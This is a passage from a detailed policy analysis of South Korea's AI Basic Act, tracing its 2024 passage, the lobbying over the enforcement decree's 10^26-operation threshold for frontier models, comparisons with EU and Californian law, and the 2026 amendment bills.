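- **17 December:** the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the bill.
- **26 December:** the full Assembly passed it, with 260 of 264 members in favour, by the count in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*.

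The crisis therefore cannot explain the main compromises. It may have reduced public attention to the last two votes, and it gave the parties a reason to show they could still cooperate on what they called people's livelihoods.

The speed of the November stage did more to limit outside advice. APC counts only two subcommittee reviews of the bill. The one on 21 November began at 10 a.m., lasted five hours and also covered separate laws on mobile phone subsidies and digital inclusion. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, members had spent the three previous days on a confirmation hearing for the head of the broadcaster KBS, and some of their staff had prepared for the subcommittee overnight.

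That day MSIT added Article 40, which lets its officials enter companies' offices and examine their documents. The ministry told members it needed this power for cases such as deepfake crimes. The argument was easy to make that year because teenagers had circulated sexual deepfakes of girls they knew, and Yoon had declared a national emergency over them. Members reportedly accepted the article with little discussion.

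An anonymous legislative aide complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it liked. PSPD, which wanted tougher rules, doubted that one or two closed reviews could have been enough. Both complained that the bill was rushed, which is believable because they disagreed about nearly everything else in it.

FPF explains that Article 40 also lets MSIT investigate suspected breaches of Article 32, the safety duty for the largest models. Public anger about deepfakes thus helped give the ministry a way to check on the most powerful AI systems, though nobody seems to have discussed this effect at the time.

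### What the rights groups asked for and what they got

The groups' most detailed requests are in an opinion paper of 31 October 2024, in which Minbyun, PSPD and two digital rights groups compared eleven bills clause by clause and proposed changes.

They were mostly concerned about harm already happening. They mentioned a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot that crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box. They also argued that existing law already let the government promote AI, which was due to receive much of a 900 billion won budget for digital innovation in 2025. They thought a new law was worth having only if it controlled risks.

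| Request | The Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Ban some uses, such as social scoring | No bans |
| Cover more high-risk fields, including education, emotion recognition, courts and elections | School assessment added; the others not listed |
| Give affected people rights and remedies | A definition of affected people, a general principle that they should receive explanations, and a right to file complaints; no specific remedies |
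| Require human rights impact assessments | Companies must only try to carry them out |
| Penalise companies that neglect high-impact duties | Fines only after a company disobeys an order |
| Put an independent body in charge | MSIT in charge |
| Use a definition of AI compatible with that of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | Adopted for "AI systems" |
| Make providers of general-purpose AI disclose an outline of their training data | Not included |
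| Cover military and intelligence uses | Defence and national security uses exempt |

Failing to get certain uses of AI banned was probably the groups' most important defeat. Only one of the eleven bills, by Kwon Chil-seung, prohibited any AI, and it left the government to decide by decree what to prohibit. The government argued that no country outside the EU had such bans and that bans could hold back industry. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* attributes their omission to industry's fear of excessive regulation. The groups had already argued that a ban would be harder to introduce once companies had invested in the products.

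The exemption for defence and national security was worse for the groups than a refusal, because it was new and they had no chance to oppose it in their October paper. Chang and colleagues write that the National Intelligence Service asked for the exemption. The agency had much better access to the government than any campaigner did.

The entry on school assessment is the one most likely to reflect the groups' influence. None of the eleven bills compared in October listed education as a high-risk field. The groups asked for it on 31 October, and the text approved three weeks later covered the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school. But the EU's Act also lists education, and many teachers and parents were already opposing a government plan for AI textbooks. One of the eight bills missing from the October comparison may also have contained the clause. The groups deserve some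 credit, but how much is uncertain.

They share the credit for the OECD definition. Ko, who wanted to limit regulation, had asked for internationally compatible definitions at the hearing.

The National Human Rights Commission did no better than the civil society groups. It wanted effective impact assessments and independent supervision, but the Act only requires an effort to conduct assessments and leaves supervision to the ministry that promotes the industry. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, a June 2026 interview, the coalition AI Civil Action says that the ministry excluded civil society from the process and never consulted the Commission. The ministry did send the groups a written reply, and a PSPD official testified, so it is fairer to say that officials heard the groups but refused most of what they wanted.

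### Where Article 32 came from

The origin of Article 32 is only partly known. Two of the eleven bills in the October comparison contained something similar. Jeong's bill included a duty to ensure the safety of generative AI. A bill from Kim Woo-young, of the opposition, would have required companies dealing with "high-risk general-purpose foundation models" to report information about their training data, the results of safety evaluations and their cybersecurity measures.

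The four groups thought "generative AI" was the wrong category, because a general-purpose model can also make predictions and decisions. They asked for a safety duty on general-purpose AI that posed a large risk to society and exceeded "a certain standard". They cited the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order as precedents, which they said required adversarial testing and government oversight of the riskiest models.

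The article as passed seems to combine these ideas. Its safety duty resembles Jeong's, but it applies to models because of their scale, not because they generate text or images. Both foreign precedents used training computation to identify the most powerful models, so either could be the source of the test. The record does not show which one was, or which legislator, official or expert proposed the test.

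The groups can reasonably claim to have encouraged the change, since they made their request on 31 October and a partly matching text appeared on 21 November. But the government's preferred bill already contained a safety duty, and the groups had not mentioned computation. The ministry's expert panel had also heard a presentation in April on the EU's law, including its rules for general-purpose AI. Other bills may also have contributed to the change.

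The campaigners do not claim Article 32 as a success either, and Chang and colleagues leave it out of their list of eight improvements on the government's original bill. They complain that the Act places no obligations, such as disclosing training data, on providers of general-purpose AI. The group was worried about copyright and privacy, and a duty to manage safety risks was a poor substitute for knowing what data a company had used to train its model.

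The case therefore does not meet the test for influence, and even if it did, it would not count as a success for safety experts outside government. Such an expert could have privately advised MSIT or an opposition legislator, but there is no public evidence of this.

A bill from Cho In-cheol, an opposition legislator, dealt more directly with the fear of losing control of AI by providing for an emergency stop on AI products. The four groups supported the idea and wanted it to apply to high-risk AI, but the final Act does not require it. An older law, the Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization, already allows MSIT to set minimum safety measures for intelligent systems, including emergency shutdown. The ministry did not appear to have issued any such measures by early 2025.

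In its announcement of 26 December, MSIT summarised the new law in three points: the committee and safety institute, support for industry, and trust in high-impact and generative AI. The summary leaves out the large models covered by Article 32.

### Whether any lawmaker spoke for safety

The bills and press reports show that APC exaggerates when it says that "no lawmakers fought to protect citizens' safety and human rights" from AI's risks. Only the minutes of the two subcommittee reviews could establish what members said there.

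On 17 December, two weeks after martial law was declared, Kim Yong-min of the opposition Democratic Party challenged the defence exemption in the Judiciary Committee. He said that someone had tracked legislators' locations during the "insurrection" and asked whether AI could be used in the same way, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. He thought that letting a presidential decree define the exemption would exclude far too much, and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that defence could have its own law later.

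Besides Kwon's bans and Cho's emergency stop, members had put other safeguards into their bills. Hwang Hee proposed letting users of high-risk AI demand an explanation, object to its use or refuse it. He also wanted developers to assess serious dangers to life and physical safety. Lee Hoon-ki proposed that companies should try to carry out impact assessments, and the Act contains a similar provision.

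But APC has a point about how hard they fought. The science committee's vote was unanimous, so no member voted against the bill over its missing safeguards. Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party did introduce the groups' draft law as a petition, but only on 3 December, a week after that vote and the day martial law was declared. The groups meant it mainly as a starting point for future amendments.

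In the Judiciary Committee, Park Jun-tae of the ruling party criticised the new power to investigate companies because it had not been in the original bills. A culture ministry official asked for a duty to disclose lists of training data, which creators' groups also wanted. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called the request unacceptable, and Yoo said that the government had settled the matter that morning and that the official had ignored the chain of command.

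In the remarks reported from the hearing and the Judiciary Committee, legislators who spoke about safety meant deepfakes, state surveillance and decisions about individuals. None of the reported remarks concerned biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or AI beyond human control. No one is reported to have spoken in favour of Article 32 before it became law.

### The case for passing the law first

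Bae, who supported the bill, recommended at the September hearing a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could refine as society discussed them. Choi, another supporter, thought the law should contain only the most basic principles for all sectors, with specific rules for each field. The Korea Times reported that companies were struggling because several ministries were pursuing their own AI policies, and that some people feared further delay would hurt South Korea's competitiveness.

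Yoo used the same reasoning in December, when he told the Judiciary Committee that this was a framework law and that the Assembly could use later bills to deal with matters needing separate rules. MSIT had also argued that AI was at an early stage of adoption, and that penalties for companies needed a social consensus first.

Passing the law with weaker duties made some sense. An earlier AI bill had already expired, and if this one had failed too, South Korea would not have had even those duties. Legislators could hardly have written good technical rules for every sector in a few months, and reformers could seek to amend the law once it passed.

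The four groups answered that companies and public agencies were already using AI to make decisions about people, so the early stage was over. They asked why penalties needed consensus when the rest of the bill apparently did not. They also saw no need to rush a law that would have little effect on high-risk AI.

The order also favoured industry, because companies got their support programmes and legal certainty at once, while people who wanted stronger safeguards had to persuade a future Assembly to reopen a law that nearly all members had just voted for. The Assembly left many of the details to the government, including the computation threshold in Article 32, which a presidential decree would set. On the day of the vote, nobody could say which models, if any, the duty would cover.

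## South Korea's enforcement decree and the threshold for frontier models

The National Assembly left the government to fill in much of the AI Basic Act by presidential decree. Article 32, whose origin is only partly known, puts a safety duty on companies whose AI took more than a certain amount of computation to train, but the Assembly did not set the amount. MSIT drafted the decree during 2025, along with notices and guidelines to explain it. The ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added two conditions. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no model in the world met all three.

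Trade associations asked MSIT to remove the threshold, while rights groups wanted the rules to cover more uses of AI. Accounts of the consultation do not mention anyone who asked for a lower threshold.

### The drafting team and the consultation

Complaints about the Act began before the decree existed. On 25 February 2025, the Korean Association for AI and Law formed a committee of 65 experts to study amendments. According to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* (2025), published that March, the committee's five subcommittees were to look at the law's scope, the duties on companies, investigations and sanctions, and special provisions to support innovation. The reported agenda did not include catastrophic risk. Choi Kyung-jin, who had asked the Assembly in 2024 for exceptions to data rules, chaired the general subcommittee. The experts mainly worried that vague terms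 such as "high-impact AI" could cover almost any company that developed AI.

A senior MSIT official told the newspaper that the government had deliberately passed the law first and would improve it later through amendments and decrees. The ministry planned to publish its draft decree by the end of June but missed that date, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. By September the science minister was Bae Kyung-hoon. A year earlier, as head of LG AI Research, he had told the Assembly that companies already had strong reasons to behave well.

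The later stages went quickly:

- **8 September 2025:** MSIT reported a draft decree to the presidential committee on AI strategy.
- **17 September:** it released the rest of the package, which included two notices and five guidelines, and began collecting opinions.
- **12 November:** it published a revised decree and opened a formal consultation, which ran for 40 days until 22 December.
- **21 January 2026:** the president signed Presidential Decree No. 36053, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.
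- **22 January:** the decree took effect together with the Act.

Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that an MSIT official described the drafting team as more than 80 private-sector experts who had collected opinions through 74 meetings. "Private-sector" here probably includes professors. The newspaper did not name the members or their employers, so a safety researcher may have been among them. Without names or minutes, outsiders cannot tell whose opinions the team collected.

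According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, MSIT staffed its support desk for the new law with experts who had helped to write the detailed rules. They advise companies in confidence and, if a company wishes, anonymously. The International Trade Administration notes that the ministry runs the desk through a trade association, the Korea Software Industry Association. The arrangement is practical because the drafters know the text best, but it also lets companies ask them privately what a rule means.

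The Ministry of Science and ICT said in the press release for its November draft, the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had gathered views from industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries. It named only the government bodies, which included the food and drug ministry, the financial and nuclear regulators, and the privacy commission. Their influence is clear because a company that meets certain duties under their laws, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met the matching duties under the AI Basic Act.

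The National Human Rights Commission was not among the bodies MSIT named. It warned that the decree was unclear enough to leave gaps and loopholes, according to Seungmin Helen Lee.

South Korea's 40-day comment period was far longer than the five days Japan allowed for its revised Basic Plan, but there was also far more to read. The trade association CCIA put the guidelines alone at 400 pages. The final versions came very late. The day before the law took effect, Yoo (2026) complained in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* that the government had not released key documents in advance.

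### What the safety duty requires

The rules for the largest models come in four layers, according to the law firm Baker Botts's summary of the September package. Article 32 of the Act creates the duty, and Article 23 of the decree sets the computation threshold. A safety notice adds conditions and describes what companies must do, and non-binding guidelines offer methods and examples.

A system falls under the duty only if it meets all of these conditions, as Digital Today reported when the law took effect:

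- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It risks affecting people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights broadly and seriously.

Baker Botts had read the September draft as covering systems that were either above the threshold or designated as high-risk by the government, which would have been a much wider scope. In all the later accounts, a system must meet every condition to be covered.

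The last two conditions weaken the duty for reasons unrelated to computation. The draft notice, as quoted by the software trade association BSA (2025), refers to the most advanced of the technologies that AI systems currently use. Under a literal reading, a model could leave the category because a competitor released something better, even though it could still do everything that had made it dangerous. The condition about broad and serious harm is circular, because a developer has to know how risky its system is before it can tell whether it has a legal duty to assess that risk.

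Once a system qualifies, its developer must do the risk assessment, mitigation and monitoring that Article 32 requires and report the results to MSIT. The September draft of the notice set the reporting deadlines at three months after the developer confirms that the system is covered, one month after a major change or the discovery of a new risk, and seven days after a serious incident. After that, reports would be due every year.

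If a company confirmed on 1 March that its new model was covered, it would have to send MSIT a first set of results by 1 June. If its testers found in August that the model could write working malware, it would have a month to report the new risk. If an agent built on the model broke into a hospital's network in October, it would have a week to report the incident.

Reports of this kind are close to what safety researchers usually ask for. In the draft guidelines, MSIT also recommended red-teaming and real-time monitoring, and listed misuse and autonomy among the risks to manage, along with bias and transparency. Misuse and autonomy cover both kinds of catastrophic risk, as well as many minor problems. The weak point is still the fine, which is small and applies only if a developer disobeys an order.

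### How much computation 10²⁶ operations is

An operation here is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a language model takes an enormous quantity of them, and a simple formula gives a good estimate for the usual designs:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token during training. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

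A model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10¹³) therefore needs about

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the South Korean line. With 16 trillion tokens it would fall just under. The European Union's AI Act uses a figure ten times lower, 10²⁵, and many models lie between the two. The first three models in this table are invented, and the last uses figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published.

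| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (South Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented model B | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented model C | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

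The threshold is the total number of operations used in the whole of training, but several sources wrongly describe it as a speed. An English version of the ministry's November press release gives the figure as operations "per second" in the main text but as a total in the annex. BSA added "per second" in its comments, and Seungmin Helen Lee defines the unit as a measure of computing speed. The confusion arises because engineers write FLOPs for a number of floating-point operations and FLOPS, or FLOP/s, for a speed.

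A threshold of 10²⁶ operations per second would never apply to anyone, because it is about a hundred million times beyond the fastest supercomputers, which perform roughly 10¹⁸ precise operations per second. But a data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

That second calculation is also a way to measure compliance. The draft guidelines allow a company to estimate its computation from theory (as the formula does), from statistics, or from hardware logs. The choice of method could determine whether the company has any duty if its model is close to the threshold, like model B, but it hardly matters for a model well above or below it.

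### Why the duty covered nobody at first

At MSIT's briefing on 17 September 2025, officials said no South Korean or foreign model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, but they expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In January the government still believed no model anywhere met the criteria, Jie reported.

The September statement is doubtful. Most leading developers keep their parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders have to estimate how much computation training took. The research institute Epoch AI had already estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If that is roughly right, at least one model had exceeded the threshold before the ministry published its draft. The January statement is easier to defend because it refers to all the criteria, and MSIT might have thought that Grok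 4 did not pose a broad enough risk. Neither report gives the ministry's reasoning about any particular model.

The 10²⁶ figure came from the United States. Asia Economy traced it to a US national security memorandum. It had also appeared in the 2023 US executive order, which had since been revoked. In November MSIT also cited California's new frontier AI law, which uses the same figure. The governor signed that law on 29 September, after MSIT had published its first draft, so the law can only have confirmed the choice.

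MSIT knew of the EU's stricter threshold of 10²⁵, which its own press release mentions. It did not explain in detail why it preferred a higher one, citing only foreign trends and advances in the technology. But the ministry had promised "minimum necessary" regulation from the start, and a threshold that no South Korean company was near fits that promise well.

### What outside groups asked for

ITIF, CCIA and BSA all attacked the threshold, and they gave overlapping reasons.

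ITIF argued that computation measures the resources a company put into a model, not what the model does in the world. A threshold that covers large language models may miss powerful vision models, and small adjustments after the main training can make a system much more capable with very little extra computation. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as chips and algorithms improve. ITIF proposed that AISI test models after release instead.

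The criticism of computation as a threshold is fair, and many safety researchers would accept most of it. The proposed replacement suits some harms better than others. Testing a hiring tool in use makes sense because its faults show up in real decisions and the company can correct them. But developers need to find out before release whether a model can guide somebody through making a pathogen.

CCIA made the same point about efficiency using a real model, DeepSeek-V3. It said the model matched the abilities of those South Korea would regulate, yet would not be covered because its training took so little computation. The table above supports the claim that DeepSeek-V3 falls below South Korea's threshold, and it falls below the EU's lower threshold as well. CCIA also argued that the rule would apply mainly to American developers while sparing South Korean and Chinese ones, which could break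 South Korea's commitments under its free trade agreement with the United States.

If MSIT insisted on a threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply only to base models, the versions produced by the main training run. Fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, would be exempt. That exemption is hard to reconcile with ITIF's warning that fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact. Fine-tuning is also one of the easiest ways to remove a model's safeguards.

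CCIA called the duties themselves "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily. The disagreement was far more about which companies the rules would cover than about what those companies would have to do.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to MSIT on the last day of the consultation. It asked the ministry to stop using computation as the threshold and to let developers submit test results and other evidence that a model did not pose a serious risk. Its main request was that the government suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain all the duties on companies. It argued that a grace period for fines was not enough because companies would still have to obey the law, hand over documents and admit inspectors.

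Seungmin Helen Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98 per cent of 101 South Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. This has little bearing on the safety duty, because hardly any start-up could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The labelling rules and the uncertain boundaries of high-impact AI were much more likely to affect them.

The rights groups, by contrast, thought the government had regulated almost nothing. According to Sangeun Lee (2025) in the newspaper Hankyung, they objected that MSIT had added no new fields to the list of high-impact AI, and that its guidelines generally left out surveillance that did not directly threaten life or physical safety. One example was the robot dogs that Hyundai Steel had deployed at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to watch workers. They also objected that hospitals, employers and banks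 that used AI on patients, job applicants and borrowers counted only as "users" and had no duty to explain anything.

At least one commentator without an obvious stake agreed with the groups that the law was weak. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min gave a privacy lawyer's opinion that the September draft was designed to sound strict but have little force.

| Group | Threshold for the safety duty | High-impact AI | Fines and timing |
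|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Remove it; test systems after release | Replace paperwork with measurable results | Warnings before fines |
| CCIA | Remove it, or cover base models only | Only AI intended for a listed field | No enforcement for six to twelve months |
| BSA | Remove it; let developers show that a model is low-risk | Cover finished systems, not the models inside them | Suspend the duties themselves |
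| Start-ups | No reported position | Worried about the burden | Most not ready |
| Rights groups | No reported position | Add fields; cover hospitals, employers and banks | Opposed to delaying fines |
| Nongovernmental safety experts | None reported | None reported | None reported |

CCIA and the rights groups both wanted businesses that use AI to bear more responsibility, but for different reasons. The groups wanted a rejected job applicant to be able to get an explanation from the employer, while CCIA wanted to move duties away from the companies that build the models.

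The empty last row is the most important one here. A safety researcher would have had obvious requests to make, such as a threshold of 10²⁵, the removal of the state-of-the-art condition, or a rule that counted fine-tuning. These were technical questions in a document the ministry was still revising, where a specialist has the best chance of being useful. The rights groups were organised enough to make such requests but cared about other parts of the law. All the reported comments on the threshold came from organisations that wanted to remove it.

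Researchers may have sent in comments even though none were reported. Journalists and law firms cover the submissions that interest their readers, and trade associations publish their own, so a short letter from a university laboratory could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What changed between September and January

The threshold stayed at 10²⁶ through every version of the decree, so the trade associations did not get what they had asked MSIT for. MSIT probably could not have granted their request, because Article 32 itself defines the duty by the computation used in training and leaves only the amount to the decree. ITIF understood this and addressed its request to the National Assembly.

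The two extra conditions helped companies more than a slightly higher number would have, but the associations were not responsible for them. Asia Economy had already mentioned advanced technology and serious effects on life and rights in its report of 8 September, before CCIA sent its comments in October. On the conditions, CCIA asked only that MSIT move them from the lower-level documents into the decree. CCIA and BSA also seem to have failed to persuade MSIT to regulate models instead of systems, since the International Trade Administration still says the duty applies to "large-scale advanced AI systems".

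The rights groups asked MSIT to expand the fields that count as high-impact AI. MSIT clearly had the power to do this, since the government can add fields by decree, but it added none in September or November. When the law took effect, Jie reported, officials said that no service in South Korea counted as high-impact AI because they reserved the term for fully automated systems. Level 4 driverless vehicles, which can drive themselves without a person ready to take over, might qualify later.

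The law thus began with no known examples in any of its ten listed sensitive fields. This was better for industry than what CCIA's proposed wording would have guaranteed. It came mostly from MSIT's narrow reading, and the ministry had announced its preference for light rules well before CCIA commented.

The grace period changed the most. On 8 September, MSIT said it would delay fines but had not decided for how long. By 17 September, the period was at least one year, during which officials could still investigate companies and order them to correct violations. By January, MSIT had also put off investigations, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

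ITIF and CCIA both asked for a delay, but only after the government had announced one. Seungmin Helen Lee attributes the grace period to requests from business for more time, including a legislator's proposal to postpone the law until January 2029, and to delays in the EU. Domestic pressure is the better explanation, because businesses had complained about the timetable since early 2025, whereas the European Commission formally proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI only in November, two months after MSIT's announcement.

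BSA has a stronger claim to have influenced the later change. In December it objected on record that investigations would continue during the grace period, and in January MSIT stopped most of them, closely matching BSA's request. However, BSA's own comments quote a September ministry document in which officials said the grace period would have practically the same effect as suspending the regulation. MSIT was therefore already moving in this direction before BSA objected, and start-ups wanted relief as well. BSA may have persuaded officials to follow through on what they had said.

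The record does not show who asked for the exception for deaths and human rights violations. The exception would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because MSIT would investigate only after people had been hurt.

**Labels on AI-made content.** Companies did not get everything they asked for. MSIT's September draft would have let them mark AI output with either a visible label or a hidden one that only software can read. In November the ministry added that anyone using a hidden label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI had made the content. BSA asked it to restore the September wording, but the added requirement was still there in January, according to Digital Today. MSIT could therefore tighten a rule between drafts and keep it over a large trade association's objection, at least on a subject the public cared about.

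BSA also wanted a foreign company's duty to appoint a local representative to depend on its revenue in South Korea. MSIT kept a test based on total revenue of one trillion won. Another trigger for the duty seems to have narrowed. In ITIF's account of the September draft, a foreign company would need a representative if MSIT had ordered it to take corrective action after a serious safety incident. In the International Trade Administration's account of the final rule, MSIT must have fined the company for disobeying an order. Some of the difference may lie in how the two organisations worded their summaries. If the rule did change, this trigger can hardly apply while MSIT is deferring fines.

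MSIT proposed its first amendment to the decree in May 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim describes measures for people with poor access to AI, such as jobseekers and farmers, and for public purchasing of AI products. The amendment was not about safety. By September 2026, a working group had begun drafting separate changes to the Act itself, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

### Whether South Korea was first

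Officials called the safety duty for frontier AI a world first. Jie reported that Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, told reporters the government was not boasting about it. The description still spread widely, though it is wrong if it means that no other law had imposed such duties.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before South Korea's. MSIT cited the thresholds in both in its November press release.

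| | South Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties took effect | 22 January 2026 | August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations, plus two conditions | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 7 days, in the September draft | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $21,000) | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $1 million |

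The Korea Herald explained the claim by saying that the EU regulates AI by its use, in areas such as hiring and health care, while South Korea applies technical thresholds. That describes only part of the EU's Act, which also sets a technical threshold for general-purpose models that is stricter than South Korea's.

South Korea compares slightly better on when its legislators acted. Its Assembly passed Article 32 in December 2024, after the EU's law but nine months before California's. The government can fairly say that South Korea was the first country outside the EU with a national law of this kind. Like South Korea, the EU began with lenient enforcement, since the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

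California's law covers a narrower range of dangers than South Korea's and defines them much more explicitly. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. South Korea's condition about broad and serious effects on life, safety and rights could cover all of these and much else, but it does not identify any particular danger for a developer to test for.

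## South Korea's 2026 revision of the AI Basic Act

MSIT began reviewing the AI Basic Act less than ten weeks after the law took effect. By autumn 2026, it had a study group of about fifty people, a second group turning their ideas into draft articles, and a growing number of legislators' bills to consider. One of those bills would let the government designate AI models that threaten national security. Most of the other proposals concerned labels, data, workers' rights and the burden on companies.

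### The study group and the drafting group

MSIT had planned to start the review in February, according to *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, from the legal publisher Chambers. The review opened on 31 March, the day MLex published Jenny Lee's article *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* (2026). Digital Today reported that the study group (연구반) had more than 40 experts, recommended by academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee. In September ZDNet Korea put the number at 50.

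The members work in three subgroups, one for academics and the legal system, one for industry, and one for civil society, and a plenary meeting reconciles their views. The press reports do not name the members or give the subgroups' sizes, so civil society's share is uncertain. If the subgroups are equal in size, it is about a third, far more than on any of the Japanese panels.

The share of safety experts is also unknown. They have no subgroup of their own, and none of the four nominating channels is specifically for them. A researcher on catastrophic risk could have entered through an academic society or the Strategy Committee, but there is no public evidence that one did.

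A few days before the launch, ZDNet Korea listed safety among the subjects for revision, along with deepfakes and the businesses that deploy AI. At the launch, MSIT's Kim Kyeong-man said the goal was to make the Act a cornerstone of national competitiveness in AI.

AI Civil Action, the coalition that accuses MSIT of excluding civil society from the original legislation, formed at about the same time, in late March, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'* (2026). It brings together environmental, women's and digital rights organisations, and its main concern is the AI Basic Act. It is unclear whether any of its members sit in the civil society subgroup.

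The drafting group (작업반) began work in September. It consists of people at about the level of subgroup head and specialists who go through the law article by article. MSIT wanted people from the study group to take part because written summaries did not fully convey what members had meant. Besides the old disputes, the drafters are considering AI agents, robots and other "physical AI", and the main issues in the bills before the Assembly.

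The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, runs the drafting group. An NIA official told ZDNet Korea that where opinions divide sharply, the drafters may write two or more versions of an article. A minority's wording could then reach the ministry even if most of the group disliked it. If NIA published the versions, outsiders could compare them with earlier requests and see whose ideas the drafters had included.

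MSIT planned to consult other government bodies and pursue the changes in the fourth quarter of 2026. There was no sign of a published government draft by early December. MSIT promised that the grace period would last at least a year, so it could end as early as January 2027.

### What companies wanted from the review

By late September, MSIT's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties in Article 31, according to ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper. Businesses were still unsure which systems counted as high-impact AI.

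On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes. Park Dong-hae's Busan Ilbo article *Regulating Even In-House AI?* (2026) reports the federation's complaint that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for outside customers. Exempting in-house AI might be reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it would be much riskier for a frontier developer, whose most capable models may run internally for months before release.

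Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the law on 16 November, ZDNet Korea reported. Kang said it was unclear who had to manage which AI risks, and that there were too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident. Kang's reported remarks concern liability after an accident and do not mention testing models beforehand.

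### Nine bills in six weeks

Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, without waiting for the study group. Ahn Se-jun's iNews24 article *From High-Risk AI Management to Looser Labelling* (2026) describes eight of them.

| Lead sponsor | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | 25 June | Businesses must limit what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
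| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | 26 June | State in law that developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | 8 July | No label for simple editing help, such as colour correction or generated backgrounds |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | 21 July | Public bodies must check security before using AI, control its access and prevent data leaks |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | 26 July | Developers add labels that machines can read; service providers add labels that people can see |
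| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | 3 August | The state may designate and manage high-risk models |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Not reported | AI that strongly affects workers' postings, tasks and management counts as high-impact |
| Not reported | Not reported | Children and teenagers join the groups the Act treats as vulnerable |

On 7 August, two of the nine bills were in a public notice period and the other seven, including the one on children, were before the Assembly's science committee. There is no sign that the committee had voted on any of them by early December. Unless the Assembly rejects or replaces them, they can remain pending until its term ends in 2028.

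Both labelling bills would make compliance easier for companies. Kim Woo-young's bill would remove a duty where AI plays a minor part in an image, with the stated aim of reducing burdens and helping the industry grow. Ahn Cheol-soo's would divide the work between the company that builds a model and the one that sells a service based on it. MSIT had already made its labelling guidance more flexible. Chambers reports that the transparency guidelines changed more than any others after four months of comments, and that the final version allows more flexible labels on output that stays inside a service.

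Two of the sponsors had been more concerned with controls in 2024, when Kim Woo-young proposed that companies report safety evaluations of high-risk foundation models and Lee Hoon-ki proposed impact assessments. Neither returned to those subjects in the 2026 bill described here, though they may not have changed their minds, since legislators sponsor many bills.

The Act already covers AI used in hiring, and Jeon's bill would extend protection to people already employed, covering software that assigns shifts or evaluates performance. Rights groups had asked for more fields to be classed as high-impact and had complained about the surveillance of workers. The bill fits their general request, but workers' organisations also had reasons to want it, so this evidence alone does not show that the rights groups influenced it.

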